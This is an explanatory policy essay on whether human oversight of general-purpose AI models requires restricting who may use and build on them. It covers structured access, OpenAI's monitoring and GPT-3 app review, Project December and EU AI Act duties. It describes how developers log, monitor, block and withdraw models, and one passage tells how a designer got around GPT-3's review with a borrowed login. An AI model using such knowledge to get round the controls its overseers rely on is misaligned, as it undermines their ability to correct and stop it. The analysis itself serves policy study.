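# Does human oversight of general AI models require restricting who may use them and build on them?

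## What restricting access means and how it could serve oversight

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, such as drafting a contract, finding a fault in a program or explaining triangles to a twelve-year-old, and companies can build it into many products. Almost a billion people now use systems of this kind, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of their abilities and risks. A few developers, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, train the most capable models and mostly keep them on their own servers. They also limit who may use the models and who may build products on them, and governments have begun to do the same. Both often give human oversight as the reason, arguing that people should be able to keep watch over powerful software and cannot do so if anyone may do anything with it.

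Whether oversight requires restricting who may use AI models and build on them depends on what "oversight" means and on who handles a request before it reaches the model.

### From the user to the model and back

Suppose a small company sells a maths tutor for phones. The tutor is a third-party application, a product that one company builds on another company's general-purpose model. When a pupil types a question, the company's server puts it into a prewritten template and sends the whole text to the model's developer through an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers. The model continues the text, and the answer returns through the API. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives a template for such a tutor. It contains a couple of maths questions with their answers, then a question about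 the 1996 presidential election with a polite refusal, in the hope that the model will refuse other off-topic questions too.

The tutor company sees the most because it has the pupil's account, the question and the answer. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises such companies to make users log in, to limit the length of what they can type, and wherever possible to have a person review outputs before anyone uses them. A tutor that answers in seconds can hardly wait for such a review, so if anyone checks the answer, it is a parent or a teacher.

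The developer receives each request but can't see which pupil sent it. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and these may include prompts and responses. OpenAI can tell one pupil from another only if the tutor company attaches a safety identifier, a scrambled code that stands for one end user. OpenAI recommends these identifiers but doesn't require them. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, a guide for software builders, describes the same method for requests to Anthropic and Meta.

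The code lets OpenAI act against one user instead of a whole organisation. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk, and it may hold back an answer while it runs further checks or permanently block an identifier (it says that it cannot currently unblock one). If an organisation's risky requests continue after a warning email, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off the whole organisation. For models under its cybersecurity checks, OpenAI says that suspicious traffic may lead to every customer of an app losing access if the app doesn't send identifiers. If it does, only the affected user may lose access, after human review and warnings. Without the codes, one pupil who kept asking about nerve agents could therefore cause all the others to lose access to the tutor. A user whose harmless requests keep failing can write to OpenAI's support staff.

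### Three senses of human oversight

"Human oversight" covers at least three different things in these debates.

- Control of the model is the power to watch how people use a model, to correct it, and to cut off a user or withdraw the model. OpenAI's logs and blocks belong here.
- Review of outputs means that a person checks a particular answer, decision or action before or after it takes effect, as the teacher does with the homework.
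- Outside scrutiny means that people independent of the developer examine the model and the developer's claims about it. A university group that measures how often the model gets fractions wrong is doing this.

A restriction can strengthen one part of oversight and weaken another, most clearly when a developer never releases a model. The developer then has complete control, but outsiders have nothing to study. Shevlane warns in *Sharing Powerful AI Models* that this prevents researchers from gaining the understanding they need to make the model safe. Outsiders can study the internals of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, but nobody can recall it.

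Reviewing a model's outputs is largely independent of restricting who may use the model or build on it. If OpenAI vetted every AI maths tutor on the market, teachers would check no more answers than before. A rule that a person must review certain outputs doesn't exclude any users by itself, though it may make a cheap product expensive. Outside scrutiny usually requires giving at least some people more access. The draft bill that Anthropic showed to US lawmakers in October 2026 would both restrict and expand access. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, the government could block dangerous releases, and developers would have to give independent evaluators routine access.

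### Forms of restriction, from mild to severe

| Form | What happens | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer logs requests and acts on signs of misuse | Users give up some privacy; nobody loses access at first |
| Use rules | The developer sets conditions on how customers may use the model and enforces them with filters or closed accounts | People who break the rules, and people whose requests merely look similar |
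| Identity checks | Users must prove who they are, as bank customers do | People who cannot or will not show papers |
| Approval of each application | A builder submits a product to the developer before launch | Builders who wait, and builders whom the developer refuses |
| Vetted access | The developer offers a model, or some of its abilities, only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked | Everyone outside the list |
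| Ban on a use | A developer or a legislature closes a whole field of use | Careful users in that field along with careless ones |
| No release | The developer keeps the model to itself | All outside users, and outside researchers |

This order is approximate, since a ban on one narrow use may affect fewer people than an identity check on everybody. Who decides can also vary. In June 2026, OpenAI opened its newest model only to customers the US government had cleared, as Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*.

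Some measures fit none of the rows because they limit what the tool can do rather than who may use it. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper on AI for cyber defense, suggests giving defenders a narrow version of a model that is useful only for software and security work. Someone who stole this version could still use it to attack computers, but not to design a pathogen.

### The case for a controlled channel

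Shevlane calls the general idea structured access, which means offering a model through a controlled channel that limits what users can do and stops them from copying or altering it. He argues that a model is both a file that people can inspect and copy and a tool that performs tasks, so publishing the file also gives people the tool.

Holding back part of the file does not help much. Researchers at Microsoft published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. Users could do nothing with the chatbot unless they found substitute code online, and then they could do everything. Shevlane argues more generally that there is no amount of "how to" knowledge that permits the good uses while preventing the bad ones. A developer also cannot take back published information or stop recipients from passing it on. A channel avoids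 these problems because it lets people use the model in certain ways without giving them the model itself.

The channel needs two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. For example, a developer that doesn't want its model used for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data or turn away customers who want diagnoses. Modification and reproduction controls prevent users from retraining or copying the model, which would let them remove the use controls. Together, these controls let a developer change its mind later about how the model may be used. Shevlane contrasts this with the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects are clear, it is too late to reverse them.

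This is a good argument for keeping a dangerous model on a server, but a weaker one for restricting who may use it there. Nearly all the controls Shevlane lists (logs, quotas, revocation and rules that change over time) work even when any paying customer can use the model. His scheme also allows for vetting users, but that needs a separate justification.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, try to supply a rule for that further step. Their principle of proportionate accessibility is that the more capable, autonomous and potentially harmful a system is, the fewer people should have it and the more conditions should apply, with allowance for how safe it has proved. They propose three tiers:

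- AI for Learning is open to everyone, anonymously if they like, with downloadable weights and deliberately limited abilities.
- AI for Exploration serves researchers and businesses. Registration, identity checks and records of use tighten as capability rises.
- Full-Scale Frontier AI stays on the developer's side, for vetted organisations and purposes, and every use is traceable to someone.

The tier depends on four axes. The capability axis draws on training compute, benchmark scores and tests for dangerous abilities, and those tests should carry the most weight at the boundary of the top tier. The autonomy axis runs from level 0, a system that only answers prompts, to level 4, a system that can acquire resources or launch further agents. The domain consequence axis covers fields such as biological design and critical infrastructure. The last axis combines the declared purpose with the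 evidence of safety. The overall tier is the highest one assigned on any axis, which Toh and Jain write as *T* = max{*T*<sub>C</sub>, *T*<sub>A</sub>, *T*<sub>D</sub>, *T*<sub>S</sub>}.

The maths tutor's purpose puts it in the lowest tier. But if it runs on a frontier model, and the model's capability counts as the tutor's, the maximum rule moves it to the highest tier regardless of its purpose. The company would then have to pass vetting or switch to a weaker model. Toh and Jain would probably accept this, since they hold that a small model provides most of the teaching value, but they give no evidence for that.

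Toh and Jain also express the principle as a formula. The breadth of access *X* runs from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anonymous download) and may not exceed a limit *B*. This limit never rises as capability, autonomy or domain consequence increases, and never falls as demonstrated safety improves. In one version, *B* is the largest *X* at which expected risk stays within a regulator's tolerance. That version is less restrictive than it looks, because it allows as much access as the risk permits. Toh and Jain call their curves illustrative and estimate neither the risk nor the tolerance, so the formula shows which way each factor can move the limit, but someone still has to decide where to set it.

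Toh and Jain consider three candidates for assigning tiers. Developers can do it themselves, which is quick but unverified. Legislatures can set thresholds, as the EU has done for its most powerful models, which is authoritative but slow and coarse. Toh and Jain prefer independent evaluation by national AI safety institutes, with an international standards body publishing the criteria. They also require access for auditors in the upper two tiers, so that outsiders can still scrutinize those models. They concede that weights leak, that some developers will publish theirs regardless, and that restricting the most advanced models concentrates capability in fewer hands.

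### The necessity argument

The claim that oversight requires restriction can be set out in four lines.

1. People can oversee a model only so far as they can observe what it does, correct it and stop it.
2. Unrestricted access for third parties takes those powers away.
3. No milder measure than restricting access keeps them.
4. So, if people are to oversee general-purpose models, someone must restrict access to them.

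The first premise is close to a definition of control, and few people dispute it. The second is true of a model that anyone can download. It is doubtful for an API, because OpenAI's logs, classifiers and blocks all work on customers whom OpenAI has never vetted. A defender may answer that logs and blocks are themselves restrictions, but then the argument shows only that a developer should keep a record and an off switch. Anyone who wants identity checks or approved lists has to rely on the third premise and show, for a particular harm, that the record and the switch are not enough.

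Measures milder than vetting users may sometimes not be enough. Closing an account after a week of warnings works tolerably well against spam, but it comes too late to stop a misuser who needed one answer on the first day. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also notes that some serious risks show only across many interactions, for instance when people coordinate across accounts. OpenAI still chose a milder measure than vetting in response. Automated systems look for patterns in content that the customer controls, and OpenAI's staff receive only a signal about the type of activity. OpenAI was testing this with early customers in August 2026, so it is too soon to say how much it catches.

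Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, give probably the most careful account of when the third premise holds. They generally prefer later measures, such as limiting the spread of harmful material or punishing the culprit, because by then people know more about what a user was doing. They would restrict capabilities when those later measures are insufficient, the potential harm is large, and a targeted restriction exists. Chemical weapons easily meet the first two conditions, because nobody can shield every possible target and punishment comes too late.

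### What restriction costs

Restricting access hurts users because the ability that worries a developer is often the one they want. For example, the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes strong coding skills as highly valuable for legitimate work and open to misuse in cyberattacks. Restrictions also hurt people who build on the models and those who would have used their products. Nobody can count the products, such as maths tutors, that were never launched because approval looked slow or unlikely.

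The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues the points about competition and privacy in *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use*. It expects paperwork to burden start-ups more than large firms, and so to protect incumbents. It also expects the records to become a target, because a thief could use logs of which companies are testing which systems to find weak points. Its main evidence comes from banking, where by its figures reporting customers' transactions cost $59 billion in one year and produced 28 million reports and 275 investigations by the US tax authority. That comparison counts only one agency's investigations and ignores deterrence, so it probably overstates the failure. A stronger objection is that nobody has properly tested higher penalties and better enforcement first. Even Cato accepts identity checks for early access to the most capable systems.

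Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restriction without a supervised alternative deepens dependence on a few providers and pushes users into channels that nobody monitors. If he is right, a restriction can reduce the control that justified it. His evidence is suggestive at best. It consists largely of chip smuggling and a survey of 302 security leaders, 69% of whom knew or suspected that staff were using AI tools their employers had prohibited. The survey is about staff evading their employers' rules, and it doesn't show where customers go when a developer refuses them access.

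Shevlane anticipated the complaint about power and questions whether openness spreads it. Someone who downloads a model can use it freely but has no say in how others use it. Some tools also mostly serve people who already have power. If handcuffs became common, for example, the police would still be the ones making arrests. He would place the developer's decisions under public rules or a neutral third party. His reply depends on how good those rules are, and where none exist, the developer decides alone.

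### Weighing misuse stopped against use lost

In an invented example of this trade-off, 100 of a model's 1,000,000 users misuse it. A screen that stops 90% of misusers and wrongly stops 1% of everyone else would block 90 misusers and 9,999 legitimate users (1% of 999,900). Although the screen is rather accurate, fewer than one in a hundred of the people it blocks are misusers, because misusers are so rare.

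Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and give a formula for it. If each user counts as one use and a block ends the use entirely, it comes to

(misuses ÷ uses) × (harm per misuse ÷ value per use) × (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses wrongly caught).

In this example, the result is (100 ÷ 999,900) × (90 ÷ 1), or about 0.009, times the ratio of harm to value. It exceeds 1, meaning the screen does more good than damage, when a misuse does more than about 111 times as much harm as an ordinary use does good.

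If each blocked legitimate user loses $50, the screen costs $499,950. That is more than the $45,000 of harm it prevents if each misuser would have done $500 of harm with spam, but far less than the $90 million it prevents if each would have done $1,000,000 of damage. The result also depends heavily on the screen's accuracy. Anderljung and Hazell mention a then-recent OpenAI detector that caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text. A screen with those rates would block about 3,460 legitimate users for each misuser it blocked.

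The costs and benefits of a restriction both depend on what alternatives blocked users have. If a rival service is nearly as good, a legitimate user's loss might fall from $50 to $5. If misusers cannot use the rival, the screen then pays for itself at about $555 of harm per misuser instead of $5,555. But if nine in ten of the blocked misusers also move to the rival, the screen prevents only a tenth as much harm, and the threshold returns to $5,555. The case for a restriction is therefore strongest where legitimate users have a good substitute and misusers do not, and weakest where only misusers have one.

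A free download is not always a substitute, because a model can be expensive to run. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish a model's release from people's practical access to it. They put the cost of the processors for running one large open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, at $200,000 or more. A well-funded criminal group might be able to pay that, but a small tutor company could not, though a smaller model might serve it well enough.

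A milder measure can also change the conclusion. Suppose the developer has human reviewers check the 10,089 flagged accounts before it blocks anyone, and they identify every misuser and clear 19 in 20 of the other users. About 500 legitimate users would still be blocked, fewer than six for each misuser. The review would take staff time and reduce users' privacy, since somebody would read what they wrote.

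Judging a particular restriction requires knowing who imposes it, because a developer selling a product and a government facing an election have different motives. It also requires knowing exactly what the restriction closes, which may be a whole model, one ability or one line of business. It matters which sense of oversight the restriction strengthens, whether it weakens another, and what the users and builders it shuts out lose, given what else they can use. It also matters whether a measure higher up the table would have kept the same power with less loss.

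## OpenAI's review of every GPT-3 application, 2020 to 2022

For a little over two years, nobody could launch a product on OpenAI's language models without OpenAI's approval. The main model was GPT-3, which continued whatever text a user gave it. From June 2020 OpenAI offered it only through an API, giving three reasons for not publishing the model. Sales would pay for research, few companies could afford to run such a large model themselves, and OpenAI could respond to misuse by changing or ending a customer's access, which it could not do once people had downloaded the model.

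The last reason is essentially Shevlane's case for a controlled channel. OpenAI went further than that case requires, because it limited the API to "approved customers and use cases". Builders joined a waitlist for access, then submitted each application for review before it went live.

### What a builder had to submit

On the request form, builders had to describe their product in no more than five lines and state its intended users and expected volume of use. They also had to say how many characters a user could type and how long the model's answers could be. They listed any safeguards, such as filters, limits on the rate of requests or people who checked outputs, and attached a video of up to two minutes for each feature. The video had to show at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. The maker of a maths tutor might have filmed a question about triangles and then one about a presidential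 election, so that a reviewer could see whether the tutor refused it. OpenAI promised to approve the request, refuse it or ask further questions, typically within two business days.

An OpenAI employee explained in jkane's forum thread *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples* that the review was mainly about safety and that OpenAI tried to tell refused applicants what to change. OpenAI used the word "safety" broadly. *Exploring GPT-3* (Tingiris, 2021), a handbook for developers, quotes a definition that covers physical, psychological and social harm, including distress and misinformation. A reviewer could have found some risk of that kind in almost any product that writes text. The handbook also notes that the review helped OpenAI plan its computing capacity.

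OpenAI's guidelines sorted uses into those it would almost always approve, those it would decide case by case, and those it disallowed. Tingiris built a sample application that answered questions only from a file of prepared answers, and put it in the first class. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) records that OpenAI clarified on 26 February 2021 that generators of tweets and Instagram posts were disallowed, and that it added detailed requirements for the case-by-case class two weeks later.

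Developers whose applications fell in the middle category had trouble predicting whether OpenAI would approve them. One developer in jkane's thread wondered whether a tool for asking questions about uploaded documents would count as a way around the limits on summarising text. He could not tell whether a grey area meant "likely to be approved" or "highly unlikely".

### Why open-ended chatbots counted as high risk

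OpenAI paid particular attention to how open-ended an application was, because a spammer could misuse one that let anyone produce large amounts of text from any prompt. Builders could reduce the risk by restricting topics, users or the length of text, by filtering and monitoring outputs, or by having a person review them. OpenAI could therefore increase human review of outputs by controlling who launched a product, at least when the builder chose that safeguard.

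Chatbots are hard to restrict because the user picks the subject. In the forum thread *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, a reply that apparently came from OpenAI's staff quoted the harms that its documentation named:

- false information on critical matters, such as whether a user is having a medical emergency
- racist, sexist or ableist persuasion
- distress, for example from encouragement to gamble, take drugs or self-harm
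- incitement to violence
- injury or damage where the model controls physical equipment

The guidelines therefore limited chatbots to those with a clear business purpose or clear value to the user. The developer who had started the thread was halfway through building a product that the rules no longer allowed. He argued that a character in a game misleads nobody by saying something false, and that the ban on "non-platonic" replies protected OpenAI's reputation rather than its users. His argument about false information was reasonable, but a game character can still distress a player. Another developer had asked a general-knowledge chatbot without content filters whether certain racist words were racist, and it repeatedly answered that they were not.

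### Project December

Jason Rohrer, an independent game designer, launched Project December in the summer of 2020. For $5, a user could talk to ready-made chatbots, such as the friendly Samantha, or make one by writing a short description of a character and a sample of its speech. This was about as open-ended as a chatbot could be, but OpenAI seems never to have reviewed it. *The Jessica Simulation* (Fagone, 2021), a San Francisco Chronicle story, reports that Rohrer got into GPT-3's test programme with a login he wasn't supposed to have, which a Twitter follower had sent him.

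One of his customers was Joshua Barbeau, a Canadian writer whose fiancée, Jessica Pereira, had died eight years earlier. In September 2020 he gave the site a few of her old messages and a paragraph about her, and talked with the resulting chatbot for most of ten hours. It made mistakes (it called her sister "our daughter"), but he still cried. Over the next months his guilt at having outlived her seemed to fade, which he credited partly to the chatbot. This is only his own account, and another user who tried the same with a dead relative reported poorer results. Jessica's sister Amanda doubted that it was a healthy way to grieve. She asked Fagone whether the user would have to grieve again if the AI became inaccessible.

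The Chronicle published the story in July 2021. Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity, and within days of the story OpenAI objected to the project. Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021), drawing on an interview in The Register, reports that OpenAI worried about users training racist or overtly sexual chatbots. Rohrer told the podcast DevNews that OpenAI also worried a chatbot might encourage a depressed person to commit suicide or tell someone how to vote. OpenAI wanted him to limit what the chatbots could do and add an automated tool to monitor conversations. He refused, and on 1 September 2021 he posted the email that ended his access.

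OpenAI did not answer The Register's request for comment, so its side comes largely from Rohrer, whose access it cut off. The worries he said OpenAI had match the harms in its documentation, and suicide is a serious one for a service that bereaved people use late at night. Rohrer called the idea that chatbots could be dangerous "laughable" and said that consenting adults could decide for themselves. He had been less sure earlier, when he told Fagone that a model like GPT-3 was "potentially dangerous".

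Rohrer's better argument, which he made to DevNews, was that recording and flagging conversations would be a gross violation of privacy. Users told these chatbots things that they told nobody else, and ordinarily even Rohrer could not read the chats. But every message to a GPT-3 chatbot already went through OpenAI's servers, so his users never had complete privacy from the company. Gadgets 360 (2021) quotes a later post in which he accused OpenAI of searching all prompts for the name "Samantha" and closing the accounts that matched. If that is true, OpenAI could already do part of the monitoring without his help. A filter that stopped dangerous replies without storing the conversation might have satisfied both sides, but there is no sign that either proposed one.

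Users lost the best version of the service. It could still run on GPT-2 and on GPT-J, an openly available model Rohrer had already connected, but Samantha was less convincing on these weaker models and he eventually shut the chatbot down. Barbeau had been rationing his chatbot because each one expired after a fixed amount of conversation, and in March 2021 his had about a third of that amount left. The public also lost a way to try GPT-3 at a time when OpenAI admitted only selected testers. Outside scrutiny was narrow too, as OpenAI had started its academic programme with a very limited number of researchers, though it had tens of thousands of applicants.

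OpenAI was able to stop Project December because it controlled the API. Its review of applications had not caught the service, which had run for about a year before the newspaper story. Using a borrowed login avoided the whole review, so a stricter questionnaire would not have helped.

### The retreat from approval

On 18 November 2021, eleven weeks after the Samantha email, OpenAI ended the waitlist, so developers in supported countries could sign up and experiment immediately. OpenAI (2021) credited better safeguards, including models that followed instructions more closely and a free content filter. It still reviewed applications before launch, although IT Pro wrote in *OpenAI tool previously thought 'too dangerous' for the public goes generally available* that this was unclear, and got no reply from OpenAI. OpenAI also published a list of prohibited content. It banned all adult content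 because its system could not reliably separate harmful material from acceptable material.

OpenAI had expected GPT-3 to be misused mainly for political disinformation. By March 2022, it had stopped hundreds of people or groups from misusing the model for a much wider range of purposes, such as spam for dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies, according to its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). OpenAI's review form had also asked every builder for the length of their outputs, which the company limited to make long propaganda harder to write, but a pilot study found that the limits had little effect on violations.

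From 25 October 2022, developers still had to send OpenAI a short form and a video, but they could launch without waiting for approval if they followed its policies and attached an identifier for each end user to their requests. OpenAI therefore gave up its veto before launch but gained a way to trace misuse to one person. On 9 November it dropped registration too, and relied on a mixture of automated and manual monitoring. The company said the change would be "more effective at preventing misuse while reducing up-front friction for developers", according to developers who quoted it in the forum thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*. Three weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, an open-ended chatbot of its own.

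OpenAI does not seem to have published how many applications it reviewed or refused, so outsiders cannot check that explanation. The best available figures are in VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*, which reports that in March 2021 more than 300 applications were using GPT-3 and the model was producing 4.5 billion words a day. A small team could review 300 applications, but OpenAI would have needed 37,500 people to read each day's output, with each person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours.

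### Approval before launch and monitoring after it

A reviewer can stop a bad product before it hurts anyone, and can ask for changes while they are still easy to make. The reviewer can also see the setting in which the text will appear. If a chatbot writes "you are worthless" in a game, the speaker may be a villain whom the player has chosen to fight, but in a counselling app the same words could do harm. A classifier given only the text may not be able to distinguish these cases, but a reviewer who has watched the video can. The form also asked whether the builder told users that a machine had written the content. Someone monitoring requests may have no way to know this, for instance when a peer-support service such as Koko uses GPT-3 to help write messages to people in distress.

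However, the reviewer sees only what the builder chooses to show. A two-minute video of a maths tutor won't reveal what thousands of pupils will type, and the company can change the tutor's instructions after approval. A spammer who writes his own advertisements has no product to submit. Monitoring covers all of these cases because it works on the requests people send. It also lets the developer discover kinds of misuse that nobody had put on a form, as OpenAI did with the medical spam.

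Monitoring intrudes on private conversations, and it finds a harmful product only after people have started using it. Janitor AI, a service for sexual role-play, already had users when OpenAI sent its owners a cease-and-desist letter in July 2023. According to Semafor's *The NSFW chatbot app hooking Gen Z on AI boyfriends*, Janitor AI's creator responded by deciding to build his own language model. That would put the service beyond OpenAI's control.

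Not all developers preferred the new system, either. In the forum thread *New Open AI App Review Process*, one developer recalled long delays under the old rules, despite the assurances on the form, but another worried that he might spend months building an app and learn only after launch that he had misunderstood the policy. An optional early ruling would have helped him without delaying anyone else.

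### Did OpenAI need to approve each application?

OpenAI had tried both approving each application and monitoring use with the GPT-3 family, and it chose monitoring. This is good evidence that by late 2022 it did not need to approve each application to keep control of the model, since it could still read requests, enforce its rules and close accounts. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had published misuse rates from before and after the change, especially because it sold access by the word and so gained from having more applications.

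It is harder to say whether the review was needed in 2020. OpenAI had little experience of how people would misuse GPT-3 and was still building the tools that later replaced approval. The review may have been a reasonable stopgap and may have taught OpenAI what to monitor. But much of what OpenAI reported learning came from real misuse, which it could also have observed by admitting customers gradually and watching their requests.

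The case also involved fairly modest dangers, such as spam, which OpenAI could limit by closing accounts. It is therefore weak evidence about a model that could give someone decisive help with a weapon in a single answer. From 20 November 2026, OpenAI will also return to requiring approval, this time for companies that resell direct access to its models, though not for ordinary applications.

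## The EU AI Act and applications built on another company's model

OpenAI's review required builders to show their products to the model's developer. Under European law, by contrast, a company that sells an AI tool for a sensitive purpose must answer for it to the authorities, which it can hardly do without knowing something about the underlying model.

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, marking exams and scoring credit, and AI that keeps products such as medical devices safe. Zenner's *The AI Act* illustrates the roles with a recruitment tool. One company develops a general-purpose model. SAP, a large software firm, builds it into a tool for choosing job applicants and so becomes the "provider" of a high-risk system. Hamburg's city hall buys the tool and becomes the "deployer", the organisation that puts the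 system to use. A start-up in SAP's place would have much the same duties but far less power to make the model's developer answer its questions.

### The proposal to move the model

Suppose the start-up's tool ranks applicants by sending each CV to a model through an API. In *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CEPS, Engler and Renda (2022) argued that such a company would find it very difficult, and at times impossible, to meet the Act's requirements. It could not look inside the model, remove parts to see what changed, or retrain it to resist hostile inputs. It would also pay for every test, because developers charge by the amount of text.

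Engler and Renda therefore wanted the Act to discourage API access for high-risk systems, though not to ban it. The law would make clear that builders who relied on an API ran a serious risk of breaking the rules. They suggested that the EU could either require developers to work with builders before and after launch, or encourage developers to sell the model itself, with documents on its data and development.

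The reasoning came from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who held that responsibility should fall on whoever can spot and reduce a risk at the lowest cost. With an API, nobody fits that description well, because the developer doesn't know how Hamburg will use the model and the start-up doesn't know how the model works. Two official drafts had each put the responsibility on one side. The Commission's original text would have left developers of general-purpose models almost entirely free of duties, because a model with no particular purpose cannot have a high-risk one. In May 2022 the French presidency of the EU Council proposed that these developers meet many of the high-risk requirements themselves. Engler and Renda doubted that any developer could foresee so many uses.

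Two months later, Engler (2022) went further in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*. He argued that a developer wanting to sell its model for use in hiring, medicine, education or finance should have to give the model to the company building the product. That company could then test the finished product as often as it liked, and regulators could hold one company responsible for everything. Developers might prefer to protect their intellectual property and keep charging for access, but he did not think this justified withholding the model when so much was at stake.

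Some of the technical argument is overstated. The start-up needs only the model's outputs to find out whether the tool marks down applicants with Turkish names. It can send 10,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in the name, which would cost $200 at an assumed cent per CV. But it cannot find out why the scores differ, or be sure that next month's version will behave like this month's, so Engler's case is stronger on these points. Having a copy of the model also helps only a company that can afford to run it and has staff who can examine it, which would rule out many start-ups.

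Once the model is moved, its developer loses the control that structured access is meant to preserve. A start-up with its own copy could remove the safeguards or have the file stolen, and the developer could do nothing about either. Engler conceded that his plan would probably make "proliferation harms", such as deepfakes and harassment, mildly worse, but he thought that moderation on online platforms had to deal with most of these anyway. That judgement was reasonable for the models of 2022, but it is harder to accept for a model that can break into other people's computers.

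Both sides appeal to oversight but mean different things by it. Keeping the model with its developer protects control of the model. Moving it to the builder allows outside scrutiny, although a builder with a product to sell is not very independent. The move may also improve the review of outputs, because a builder that knows the model's weaknesses can tell the recruiters in Hamburg which mistakes to look for.

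The two aims conflict only if scrutinizing a model requires having a copy of it. A developer could instead let the start-up's testers examine a fixed version on the developer's servers, with deeper access than ordinary customers get.

### What the Act requires instead

The EU neither discouraged APIs nor forced developers to hand over their models. It spread the duties along the chain.

Article 14 obliges the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of "automation bias" (the tendency to trust a machine's advice too much), interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In Hamburg, these would be recruiters who can overrule a ranking.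 The Act does not generally require anyone to check each output. The main exception is for systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Two people must usually confirm a match from such a system before anyone acts on it.

Article 53 requires the model's developer to give documentation to companies that build on it. The minimum list in Annex XII includes the tasks the model can do, the rules for acceptable use, the model's size and design, and the type and origin of its training data. The start-up might learn from this that the model was trained partly on web pages, but the documentation need not cover whether the model ranks women over fifty below equally qualified men.

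The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July, comes closer to what Engler and Renda wanted. Under the revised Article 25, the supplier of a model and the provider of a high-risk system built on it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. Breaches can now lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the example of an insurance-claims tool that an integrator has customised on a third company's model. The companies have to settle in their contracts who can explain the model, who controls updates and who helps with the official assessment.

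The amendments are more specific about cases where a company sells a complete AI system, such as a general chatbot, and someone else turns it into a high-risk system. The original company must supply technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and give the new provider targeted access for testing. These duties do not apply if the original company has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

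The duty is meant to give builders more access, but that exemption could leave some of them with less. A developer can avoid the work by adding a sentence to its terms of use that bars everyone who builds on its product from using it in hiring, education and credit. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, another Brussels think tank, shows why developers might do this. Companies with no high-risk products of their own may be drawn into helping their customers comply, and CERRE wants the EU to clarify how far that obligation goes.

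Nobody yet knows how developers will respond, because the EU has postponed these duties along with the other high-risk rules. It said it did so because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than it had expected.

| Duty | Who owes it | When it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff in understanding AI (Article 4) | Providers and deployers | February 2025 |
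| Document the model for builders (Article 53) | Developers of general-purpose models | August 2025, or August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Make human oversight possible (Article 14) and carry it out (Article 26) | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education; August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices |
| Cooperate with builders and agree on access (Article 25) | Original providers, model suppliers and builders | The same dates as for human oversight |

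In October 2026, the start-up can expect documentation for a newly released model, but Article 25 does not yet entitle it to technical access. The Act does not yet require Hamburg to have anyone oversee the rankings, though data-protection law already limits fully automated decisions.

### The Commission's power to withdraw a model

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 93, it can ask a developer to meet its obligations, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask for a risk to be reduced only if an evaluation has raised serious and well-founded concern about a systemic risk, roughly a large-scale danger from the most capable models. Article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and request access to the model through an API or by other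 means, including its source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission does not seem to have restricted any model in the first two months. If it restricted the model that the hiring start-up uses, the start-up and every other European business that had built on that model could lose their products without having broken any rules.

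Even so, this power is less of a burden on ordinary users than vetting is. A public authority gets some control of the model, and the evaluations add outside scrutiny, but while the model stays on sale, nobody has to prove who they are or wait for approval. The weakness is delay, because evaluations take time.

### Who should answer for a modified model

The start-up became the provider of a high-risk system by selling a general model as a tool for ranking applicants. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that it would become the provider of a general-purpose *model* only if its modifications took more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

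For a model that took 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, the line is at 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Suppose the start-up fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further) on 50,000 CVs of 1,000 tokens, or pieces of words, each. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. If the model has 100 billion parameters, the fine-tuning takes about 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, roughly 1/300,000 of the number needed to reach the line.

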